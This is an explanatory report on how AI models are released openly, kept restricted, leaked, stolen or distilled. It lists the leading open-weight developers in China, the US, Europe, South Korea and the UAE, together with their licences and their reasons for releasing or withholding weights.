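# Who releases, leaks and copies AI models worldwide, and how they can be tracked

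## What counts as an open model, a restricted model and a leak?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. A restricted model is one whose developer withholds the weights or limits its use to approved people, countries or purposes. A leak happens when someone publishes restricted weights without the owner's consent. DeepSeek's R1, from China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, from the United States, are open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-5 is restricted, even though anyone can sign up to use it, because OpenAI withholds the weights.

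Most open-weight models reach the public through a hub, a site that hosts model files for download. The main hub, Hugging Face, began sharing a few language models in 2019 and had more than two million models by late 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the site's complete download history. Some people also leak, steal, copy or resell models whose owners meant to keep control of them.

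### Weights, and what a copy allows

A language model turns the words of a prompt into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into words. The weights are the stored numbers used in those multiplications. During training, software adjusts them a little after each batch of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 study by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that the model's behaviour follows from these values. Someone who has the weights and the much shorter code that runs them has the model.

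A model file can be small enough to fit on a memory stick. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes. Models of about that size, with 7 to 9 billion weights, accounted for a third of the downloads counted in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covered some 1,500 open language models. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a server.

People who use a model through a company's interface send requests to the company's computers, so the company can log or refuse a request or close the account. People who have the model's file can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. This is useful both to hospitals with confidential records and to criminals. They can also retrain the model, merge it with another, remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. Some companies let customers retrain a model through the interface,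 and some users trick restricted models into giving forbidden answers, but in both cases the model still runs on the company's computers.

A developer cannot recall published weights because it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. A hub can take a model down, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central site that could remove it. A developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Access through an interface, however, can end within an afternoon, as it did for two of Anthropic's models after a US government directive in June 2026 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

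Very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA expected takedown requests to work better against them than against models that fit on a laptop.

### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Later authors have split or merged these levels to suit their purposes. The levels below are the useful ones for questions about releases and leaks.

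| Degree of access | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Limited interface access | Approved users can send requests | GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |
| Open interface access | Any customer can send requests, and sometimes retrain the model | GPT-5 |
| Gated download | The file, after accepting terms or giving details | Meta's Llama models |
| Open weights | The file, with no gate | DeepSeek's R1 |
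| Full open source | The file, the training code and detailed information on the training data, free for any use | Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

A developer can move a model along this scale through a staged release, widening access step by step so that problems show up while few people have access.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates gated from non-gated downloads and treats only non-gated downloads as what people usually mean by "open-source" release. But many gates on Hugging Face ask only for a username and an email address, and a model is still open-weight if its gate opens for everyone. If the developer reads each application and turns some away, the model is restricted, and an approved applicant who posts the file publicly has leaked it.

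A licence that forbids certain uses does not by itself make a downloadable model restricted, because such terms are hard to enforce and the file works just as well for someone who ignores them. Lambert and Brand likewise count any weights on Hugging Face as open-weight, whatever the licence.

"Open source" is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot lawfully share may be withheld but must be described. Llama does not meet the definition because of its licence and its missing training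 code. BLOOM, a model by the BigScience research project, comes with weights, data and code, but it does not qualify either because its use is restricted. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, a 2026 article by the Open Source Initiative, notes that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey have an approved licence, but that this does not show that they meet the definition. Most models that the press calls open source are only open-weight, and models with disclosed training data have made up a shrinking share of downloads.

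### Who can restrict a model

The developer is the first to decide whether to release a model's weights. It may withhold them to protect an investment that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, to keep safeguards in place, or to allow more time for testing.

Governments can also intervene, usually citing national security. In 2024 the US position was permissive, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights. By mid-2026 the US position was hard to describe. An executive order of June 2026 states that it authorises no mandatory licensing of AI models, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats as its most important clause. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, nonetheless describes the result as de facto licensing, because the government used export controls that same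 month to force Anthropic's models off the market. Those controls lasted until 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). OpenAI also apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). By October the administration had not published its framework for such cases, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists which models it covers among the unknowns.

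In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the rules would cover transferring the technology or deploying it on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American directive, by contrast, cut off interface use. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, have completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing.

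It is uncertain how far Beijing will go. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's July speech praising open source also called for security and control, and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a reminder that the state could stop the outflow if it chose.

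### Altering, copying and taking

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually for a particular task. A law firm might fine-tune a released model on its own contracts so that the model drafts in the firm's style.

Quantization means storing the weights at lower precision. In a common method, software divides each block of weights by a scale *s* and rounds every result to a small whole number *q*. When the model runs, it uses *s* × *q* in place of the original weight. With four bits per weight, *q* can take only 16 values, and the 14-gigabyte model above shrinks to roughly 3.5 gigabytes. It then fits on an ordinary laptop but loses some accuracy. Fine-tuning and quantization both produce a derivative, which is a model made from the weights of an earlier one.

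Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, and it doesn't require the teacher's weights. For example, someone might put a million questions to a restricted model through its paid interface and train a smaller model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, and the practice is a kind of taking only when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

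In a leak, a model's file becomes public. Meta's LLaMA, which the company had offered to approved researchers, leaked in March 2023 when it appeared online for anyone to download. In weight theft, the taker keeps the file. An intruder might, for example, copy a model from a company's servers and run it in private. A theft also becomes a leak if the thief later posts the file. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, which is consistent with the LLaMA case only if a leak does not by itself count as theft.

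### Six types of actor

Sorting people and organisations by what they do with a model gives six types.

| Type | What the actor does | Owner's consent | Do the weights move? | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing developer | Publishes the weights of its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repackager | Converts or adapts released models so that others can run them | Yes, within the licence | Yes | Yes |
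| Leaker | Publishes restricted weights | No | Yes | Yes, though the person often stays anonymous |
| Thief | Takes restricted weights and keeps them private | No | Yes | No |
| Distiller | Trains a model on a restricted model's outputs without permission | No | No, only outputs | No, though the resulting model may be |
| Access reseller | Sells or shares use of a restricted model without permission | No | No | Partly: customers must find it, the owner must not |

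Developers who release models and people who repackage them act with the owner's consent, and what they do is normally lawful. Leakers, thieves, distillers and access resellers act without that consent. A count of open-weight releases therefore excludes leaked models, however many people download them, and anyone who converts leaked weights into a more convenient format is spreading the leak.

Consent is a better test than legality for sorting actors, and the legal position can be recorded separately, because the two do not always coincide. A Chinese company that published its own weights despite an export ban would be breaking the law, but nobody would have taken anything from it. A repackager may ignore a licence condition. Breaking into a server is a crime in most countries, but a distiller or reseller may only have breached a contract.

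One organisation can belong to two types. A company that trains a model on a rival's answers without permission and then publishes the weights is both a distiller and a releasing developer. Publishing the weights does not make the training authorised, and the release still does not count as a leak. The terms "open" and "restricted" describe models, not companies, since OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss but withholds those of GPT-5.

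### What counts as one actor

Suppose a company publishes models from its corporate account, its research arm publishes under a separate name, and one of its engineers posts a fine-tuned version from a personal account. Counting hub accounts gives three actors, while counting ultimate owners gives one, or two if the engineer was working independently. If the company then opens an account for each product team, the number of accounts rises even though no new actor has started releasing models. Alibaba already publishes its Qwen language models and its Wan video models under separate names.

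Assigning actors to countries raises the same difficulty. Lambert and Brand sort releasing organisations by headquarters into three regions: the United States, China and Europe. They count AI21 Labs, which was founded in Israel, as American, and Hugging Face, which has French founders and a New York office, as European. Developers in South Korea or India don't fit any of the three regions.

Longpre and colleagues also use headquarters, but they label groups without one "International" or "Online" and, to protect privacy, don't assign personal accounts to a country. Those groups and accounts drew 57.6% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. China's share was 17.1% of all downloads, or 40% of those assigned to a country. In Lambert and Brand's data, which concentrate on prominent language models, China has 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads up to March 2026, or 56%.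 The two studies cover different dates and kinds of model, so differences in how they assign models to countries explain only part of the gap.

Counts also depend on who gets credit for a derivative. In the direct count by Longpre and colleagues, the leading developer of that year is lmstudio-community, a repackager, with 16.4% of downloads against DeepSeek's 9.6%. Their second method credits whoever trained the original model, so a pure repackager loses its place in the ranking. Lambert and Brand leave files converted for personal computers out of their count of derivatives, since such re-uploads would inflate the figures for small, popular models.

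Analysts can choose a rule for counting who releases models and apply it, because the accounts are visible. They can rarely do this for leakers and thieves, because a pseudonym on a forum may belong to one person, a group, or someone already counted under another name.

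## Which companies and countries release open models?

Developers that release models are the easiest actors to list because they publish under their own names. Companies in China and the United States release most of the leading open-weight models. France, Switzerland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also have notable developers.

The number of models on a hub is a poor guide to the number of developers. In August 2026 Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories, the folders that hold a model's files, but 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 downloads in total. These figures come from The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's summer report. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the site's new repositories, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's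 autumn report.

Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open-weight models, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in early September. The list is cumulative, so it may include organisations that no longer release anything.

### The main developers

The table lists each developer's leading open model and, where known, its total number of weights in billions (B) or trillions (T). Most of the details come from Interconnects, press reports and a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), rather than from the developers' own pages. A dash marks an unconfirmed licence.

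| Developer | Country | Main family | Leading open model | Licence | Recent release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Qwen3.8 (27B and 125B versions) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | MIT | V4.1 Flash, by October 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Kimi K3 (2.8T) | Own, with a revenue threshold | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
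| Z.ai | China | GLM | GLM-5.3 | Own, with a security review for the largest users | GLM-5.3, September 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M | MiniMax M3 | Own, with a revenue threshold | MiniMax M3, by October 2026 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MIT | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, by October 2026 |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan (Hy) | Hy4 preview (770B) | Apache 2.0 | Hy4 preview, August 2026 |
| Meta | US | Muse, formerly Llama | Muse Spark Open (816B) | Own, with a revenue threshold | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
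| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling | Inkling (952B) | — | Inkling-2-Mini, autumn 2026 |
| Reflection AI | US | Beam | Beam (501B) | — | Beam, October 2026 |
| Arcee AI | US | Trinity | Trinity Large (400B) | — | Trinity Large, January 2026 |
| NVIDIA | US | Nemotron | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | — | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, autumn 2026 |
| Google | US | Gemma | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | TimesFM 3.0, August 2026 |
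| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b (120B) | Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
| IBM | US | Granite | Granite 4.2 (30B) | Apache 2.0 | Granite Docling V2, about 1 December 2026 |
| Ai2 | US | Olmo | Olmo 3 | Open source, with data and code | Olmo 3, November 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 (1T) | — | Clipstral, about 1 December 2026 |
| Institute of Foundation Models | UAE | K2 | K2-Horizon (375B) | Apache 2.0 | K2-Horizon, September 2026 |
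| Trillion Labs | South Korea | Gravity | Gravity-30B (30B) | Apache 2.0 | Gravity-30B, August 2026 |

Baidu, ByteDance, AMD and Microsoft are missing from the table because they stand out more for their number of releases than for one leading model.

Most of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which splits the network into many parts and uses only a few for each word. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights but uses 52 billion at a time. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion out of 320 billion. The total determines how much memory a user needs, and the number in use roughly determines how much computing each word takes.

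A company may announce an open model before anyone can download it. Mistral previewed Large 4 three weeks before it published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A ranking dated 1 September in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for models whose developers have promised weights but not released them. Release dates can also differ between sources. Lambert puts GLM-5.3 in August, while Interconnects puts it on 4 September.

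### Licences

Lambert divides the licences into permissive and custom. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change, sell and pass on a model if they keep the licence notice. Custom licences add conditions. Moonshot and Meta require a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million by running Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open for customers. MiniMax sets a threshold of $20 million a year for M3, and Z.ai requires a security review of companies above $10 billion that want to use GLM-5.3.

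Some licences also require users to credit the model. If a product runs on Kimi K3 and has more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the licence requires it to display the name "Kimi K3". Lambert notes that users have largely ignored such branding rules, and that courts have not tested many of the licence terms.

Several developers apply different terms to different models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June, then wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3 but kept MIT for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Meta likewise chose Apache 2.0 for its smaller Muse-Glimmer-30B. Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for most Qwen models but put Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under a licence of its own. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed it to restrict use remotely, but it switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

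Large models do not always come with stricter terms. Tencent's Hy4 preview, at 770 billion weights, is under Apache 2.0.

### China

Meta and Mistral dominated the early history of open language models. Lambert's timeline of key releases begins with five of their models, from LLaMA in February 2023 to Llama 3 in April 2024. LLaMA was restricted at first, so Meta's first open-weight release on the list is Llama 2, in July 2023. The first Chinese entry is DeepSeek V2, in May 2024. Of the eleven models listed after Llama 3.1 in July 2024, ten are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Lambert chose the models for their importance, so the list does not measure how many models each country released.

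Many more Chinese companies began to publish models after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) found that Baidu went from no releases on its site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before. Baidu and MiniMax had previously preferred to keep their models closed.

Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* reports that large technology companies began releasing open models first, followed by startups and then companies from other industries. By autumn 2026, robot makers such as AgiBot and Unitree were publishing training data and control policies, which are models that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. Inclusion AI, part of the financial technology company Ant Group, released a 16-billion-weight language model and an image model in the first week of September.

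Of the three companies whose growth Hugging Face measured, only Baidu was new to the site. ByteDance and Tencent were already releasing models and released more. Baidu's Unlimited-OCR, which reads text in scanned documents, has only 3.3 billion weights, but it was downloaded 1.85 million times in under a month. That made it the most downloaded of fifteen notable models in *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a review of releases from mid-June to mid-July.

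Alibaba has released the broadest range of open models, with more than 460 according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, and other developers build on its Qwen models more often than on any other family.

Chinese companies also release the largest models. Hugging Face's summer report shows that in almost every month from January to August 2026, the largest open model from a Chinese developer was larger than the largest from an American one. The largest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. In July, for example, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, with 952 billion weights, on the 14th, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large.

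The AI Wire reports that Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost no models with fewer than 70 billion weights, although open developers used to start with small models and work up. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Alibaba and Tencent publish models of every size.

A model's size does not reliably predict its ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming tasks, Kimi K3 scored 21% and the newer GLM-5.3 scored 40%, according to results Mistral published.

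### The United States

AMD and NVIDIA each published over 200 new open models in the first eight months of 2026, more than anyone else. Both make chips that run AI models, and the releases help them demonstrate their hardware. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) counts more than 600 NVIDIA repositories in the year to July. That count covers a longer period and includes datasets and software as well as models, but it leaves out repositories with fewer than 500 downloads and fewer than ten likes. NVIDIA funds AI World's research programme, though Hugging Face also ranks NVIDIA as the strongest contributor among large technology firms.

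Google, Meta and Microsoft are also among the largest contributors in AI World's count. Many of their models are small. Microsoft's Phi-4 runs on a gaming graphics card that costs about $1,500, and Google's TimesFM 3.0, which forecasts how a series of numbers will continue, has only 330 million weights. IBM concentrates on business tasks. Its latest release, Granite Docling V2, converts documents and comes in versions with 2 billion and 500 million weights, according to the AIAIAI.FYI news feed *Open source*.

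Hugging Face's summer report found that most American releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. The report counted releases, so a company that published ten converted versions of one Chinese model would add ten to the total. Several American companies could therefore still have large models of their own.

The startup Arcee AI began releasing Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights, on 27 January (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Thinking Machines followed with Inkling in July. It had previously relied on other developers' open models for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. The company's smaller Inkling-2-Mini received 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days that autumn, the fastest rise of any Western model on the site.

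Two more large American models came out in October, after Hugging Face's summer count. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Reflection AI, a New York company, released the weights of Beam the next day.

Reflection announced Beam, its first open model, on 5 October, when it already had contracts with several US government agencies and agreements for billions of dollars' worth of computing, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). The company is competing for American companies that have adopted Chinese open models because they are cheap. Providers charge by the token, a piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Reflection argues that Beam needs fewer tokens to finish a task, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026),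 but it does not try to match the Chinese price per token.

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. A model priced at $2 per million tokens that uses three million on a task costs $6, while a model priced at $4 per million that uses one million costs $4. Whether Beam saves enough tokens to make up for a higher price will vary with the task, and the claim that it does comes from Reflection itself.

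Neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line test. Marshall bases this comparison on scores the two companies published themselves, so it is unlikely to be biased against them.

The United States is strongest in open source in the strict sense, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does this with its Olmo models, Hugging Face does it with SmolLM, and so do the research group EleutherAI and the Marin project. These models are much smaller than Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open. Lambert notes that NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of the training data for Nemotron, so AI World is too generous in describing it as credibly fully open. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that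 the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Europe

Mistral is Europe's leading developer of open models. Its first model on Lambert's timeline is Mistral 7B, from September 2023. No American developer in the table has released a model as large as Mistral's Large 4. Mistral also publishes a compressed version of Large 4 that runs on four NVIDIA data-centre chips.

Large 4 is competitive with Chinese models on some tasks. Mistral trained it for three more weeks after the preview, using customer feedback, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, about level with GLM-5.3, which scored one point lower. On CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair security flaws in real software, Large 4 scored 79%, the same as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Mistral also releases small models, such as Clipstral, which has 1.24 billion weights and matches text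 with images and video.

The Swiss AI initiative trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. According to Mozilla, this release is more open than any of the sixteen it compared, most of which come from companies.

Hugging Face groups the Swiss project with EU-funded efforts that have similar aims. It also credits France, Germany and the United Kingdom with specialised model families and work by research institutes and national programmes. In Britain, the principle that publicly funded software should be public has influenced several government-backed AI projects. These efforts are harder to list than company releases because a single model may have many partners in several countries. BLOOM, released in July 2022, is an early example of such a collaboration.

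### South Korea and the UAE

South Korea has the clearest national programme. Its National Sovereign AI Initiative began in mid-2025 by naming five companies to build competitive domestic models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. Naver is the country's main search company, NC AI comes from the games industry, and Upstage is a startup. In February 2026, three South Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending list at the same time. The list ranks models by recent attention.

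South Korean developers outside the original five also release models. Trillion Labs published Gravity-30B on 30 August 2026, and Interconnects recorded 529 downloads about a week later. GLM-5.3 reached 410,000 downloads in less time.

Despite the programme, South Korea still works with foreign developers. In March 2026 it announced a data-centre partnership with the American company Reflection AI that is also meant to bring Reflection's open models to South Korea.

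The UAE began releasing open models early. AI World counts Falcon, a family of models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, among the few large open releases before 2025. The country's most recent large model is K2-Horizon, which the Institute of Foundation Models at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released on 4 September 2026. It has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time. K2-Horizon scored 37.8 on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests and is published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3 scored 48.6 and IBM's much smaller Granite 4.2 scored 16.5.

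### Training from scratch and adapting

A developer can train a model from scratch, starting with random weights and adjusting them on data it chooses, or adapt a model by starting with weights that someone else has released. Adapting is far cheaper because the original developer has already paid for most of the computing. However, a developer that adapts a model depends on the original developer for any new generation of it.

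Counts of releases mix original models with models derived from them. When Hugging Face ranked the sources of popular new models in 2025, individual users as a group came fourth, ahead of most countries' companies, but much of what individuals publish is adapted or compressed from company models. National rankings have the same problem. Most new models that trended on the site that year came from China or were derived from a Chinese model, so some American and European releases in the tally have Chinese origins.

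Only a few developers publish enough to show how their models were made. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training text, training code, logs and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), so outsiders can follow the model's development from the beginning. For a model like Beam or Kimi K3, outsiders have only the finished weights and the developer's description of how it made them.

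There appears to be no published count of countries where developers train models from scratch, but a reasonable minimum is six: China, the United States, France, Switzerland, South Korea and the UAE. The evidence is strongest for the United States and Switzerland, where Ai2 and the Swiss AI initiative have published their data and code. China and France have developers whose original model families other people adapt. The evidence is less certain for South Korea and the UAE. South Korea set up its programme to produce domestic models, and the UAE's Falcon and K2 families have their own names and designs, but neither fact proves that every model was trained from scratch.

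The number of countries that release models of any kind is higher. In a ranking by Longpre and colleagues, reproduced by The Decoder, the most downloaded new models of 2025 came from eight countries: China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, France, Israel and Spain. South Korea and the UAE bring the total to at least ten. Some of the others probably train from scratch as well. Britain's Stability AI, for instance, is one of the large industrial laboratories that Hugging Face credits with the West's early lead.

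Japan, India, Singapore, Russia and the countries of Latin America are not in the ranking. Their absence is weak evidence that they lack developers who train models from scratch, because the ranking measures downloads and shows only the most popular sources. South Korea and the UAE are also missing.

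## Why do developers release their models, and why do some stop?

A company that publishes a model's weights lets its rivals run the model without paying to train it. Developers still publish weights because they want to sell something else, win users from a market leader, recruit staff, follow the customs of science or make their country less dependent on foreign suppliers. Most have several of these motives. They tend to stop, or to tighten their terms, when releasing models no longer serves those motives or when a government intervenes.

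### Selling chips and cloud services

NVIDIA sells chips, and its customers need models to run on them. Economists call such products complements, so cheaper models increase demand for chips. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, adds that open models protect NVIDIA from its largest customers. If a few companies had all the good models, they would buy most of the chips and could afford to design their own. Open models spread demand across thousands of smaller companies that could not afford to do so.

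In a press release of 1 December 2026, NVIDIA presented its new open models as a way to advance US technology leadership. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the company's slogan at the event was "own your own intelligence". The slogan fits the commercial motive, since a company that runs a model on its own premises has to buy the chips.

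Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, gives away most of its Qwen models and charges businesses for computing and for integrating the models into their systems. It promotes Qwen as an "AI operating system" and cites HP and AstraZeneca as clients, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across South-East Asia. But people who download Qwen don't have to rent computers from Alibaba, and Meinhardt and colleagues think it is still unclear how much money such strategies will make.

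DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with companies that do. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies.

### Winning users and staff

Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Li also mentioned contributing to research. Openness matters more for a Chinese company than for an American one, because foreign customers wary of sending data to China can run the model on their own machines.

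Chinese developers also compete on price. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on the Intelligence Index. These figures come from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

Once some companies release good models for free, others find it harder to charge for theirs. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, but the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

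Open models can also help a new company to recruit. Luong gives Moonshot and MiniMax as examples of newcomers that used popular releases to attract talent, capital and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. The listing is good evidence of its appeal to investors, but only indirect evidence of its appeal to engineers. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in an interview quoted by Lambert that American open developers lack people more than money, because most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A newcomer that cannot outbid those companies can at least offer researchers work that outsiders will see and use.

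### Scientific customs

Researchers publish so that others can check their work and build on it, and many AI researchers see releasing weights the same way. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, releasing a model also gives researchers at Chinese labs credibility with their peers abroad. DeepSeek published a technical report on R1 two days after releasing the model, and later a peer-reviewed version with a 12-page safety report. Ai2 publishes more than any of the Chinese companies, including its data and training code.

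The Chinese government has encouraged this custom. In a recent policy document, it asks academic institutions to consider counting open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess performance.

### National independence

China's government has supported open-source AI since its 2017 development plan, partly to reduce the country's reliance on foreign proprietary software. Its foreign ministry promotes "equal rights to develop and use AI", an implicit contrast to American export controls. South Korea and Switzerland have also funded national models.

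Singapore took a cheaper route when it adapted Qwen3. Nobody can take away its copy of the model, but it depends on Alibaba for the next generation. A country that runs an open model on a foreign company's cloud is even more dependent. Huawei, for example, offers DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa.

### The "two loops" argument

Luong argues that open release strengthens China through two feedback loops, one digital and one physical.

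The digital loop begins when a lab publishes a model under a permissive licence. Many people adopt it because it is free, and some improve it or adapt it to new tasks. Other labs build on the results, so they can skip pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. The better models attract more users, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek, for instance, trained one of its smaller models on top of Qwen and says the model can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to describe videos, and in late 2025 its version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face.

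The physical loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer starts using a cheap open model, and the company's cameras and machines produce data that isn't available on the internet. The manufacturer uses the data to improve the model, gives it harder tasks and collects better data. In one Guangdong factory, AI improved quality inspection by using images from high-definition cameras. Repair rates fell by 20%, which saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

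Small models connect the digital and physical loops. A factory can adapt models from the digital loop within days, and it provides the work and the data for them. Small models need few advanced chips, so Luong concludes that US chip controls slow the training of the largest models but hardly affect the physical loop.

The evidence for the digital loop is good, but its benefits are not confined to China. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and any American lab can study and adapt the same weights. The physical loop is less certain, because factories own their data, which improve Alibaba's or DeepSeek's next model only if the factories share them. Luong acknowledges that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data, and quotes Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie, who called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The Guangdong example shows that AI can improve inspection, but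 not that the inspection data improved anyone's base model.

Luong also describes China's approach as state-directed and links government support to the growth of Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The timing alone cannot prove the link, because ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush to build language models in the same period. The American total grew too, almost tripling from a much higher base.

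Meinhardt and colleagues describe a less centralised field, in which more than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models and no single firm or business model dominates. These organisations include startups, university laboratories and large technology companies. They think the state has mainly created good conditions through education, research funding and computing infrastructure, and has seldom subsidised open developers directly. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund and apparently had little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention.

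The two accounts are partly compatible, since a feedback loop can run without anyone directing it. But the Stanford account better explains why the releases began, and it implies that Chinese companies will stop at different times, as their commercial interests change. The state could still end all the releases at once, even though it did not organise them.

### Closures and stricter licences

Meta was the main American exception to closed development until the second half of 2025, when reports suggested that it might keep its next flagship model, code-named Avocado, proprietary. It published weights again in October 2026, with Muse Spark Open, but it may have a stronger model that it is keeping to itself.

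Alibaba still releases some Qwen models openly, but it has never released them all. Qwen3-Max, from 2025, has a trillion weights and is available only through an interface. The largest open Qwen3 models in the Stanford brief have 235 billion and 480 billion weights.

Licences became looser in 2025, and some became stricter again in 2026.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5: restrictive terms for two sizes | Qwen3: Apache 2.0 | Mostly Apache 2.0, but own licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
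| DeepSeek | V3: limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use | R1: MIT | V4 Pro: MIT |
| Moonshot | — | Kimi K2: MIT, with credit required from the largest users | Kimi K3: also a separate agreement for companies that earn over $20 million by running it for customers |
| Z.ai | — | GLM-4.5: MIT | GLM-5.3: own licence, with a security review for the largest users |

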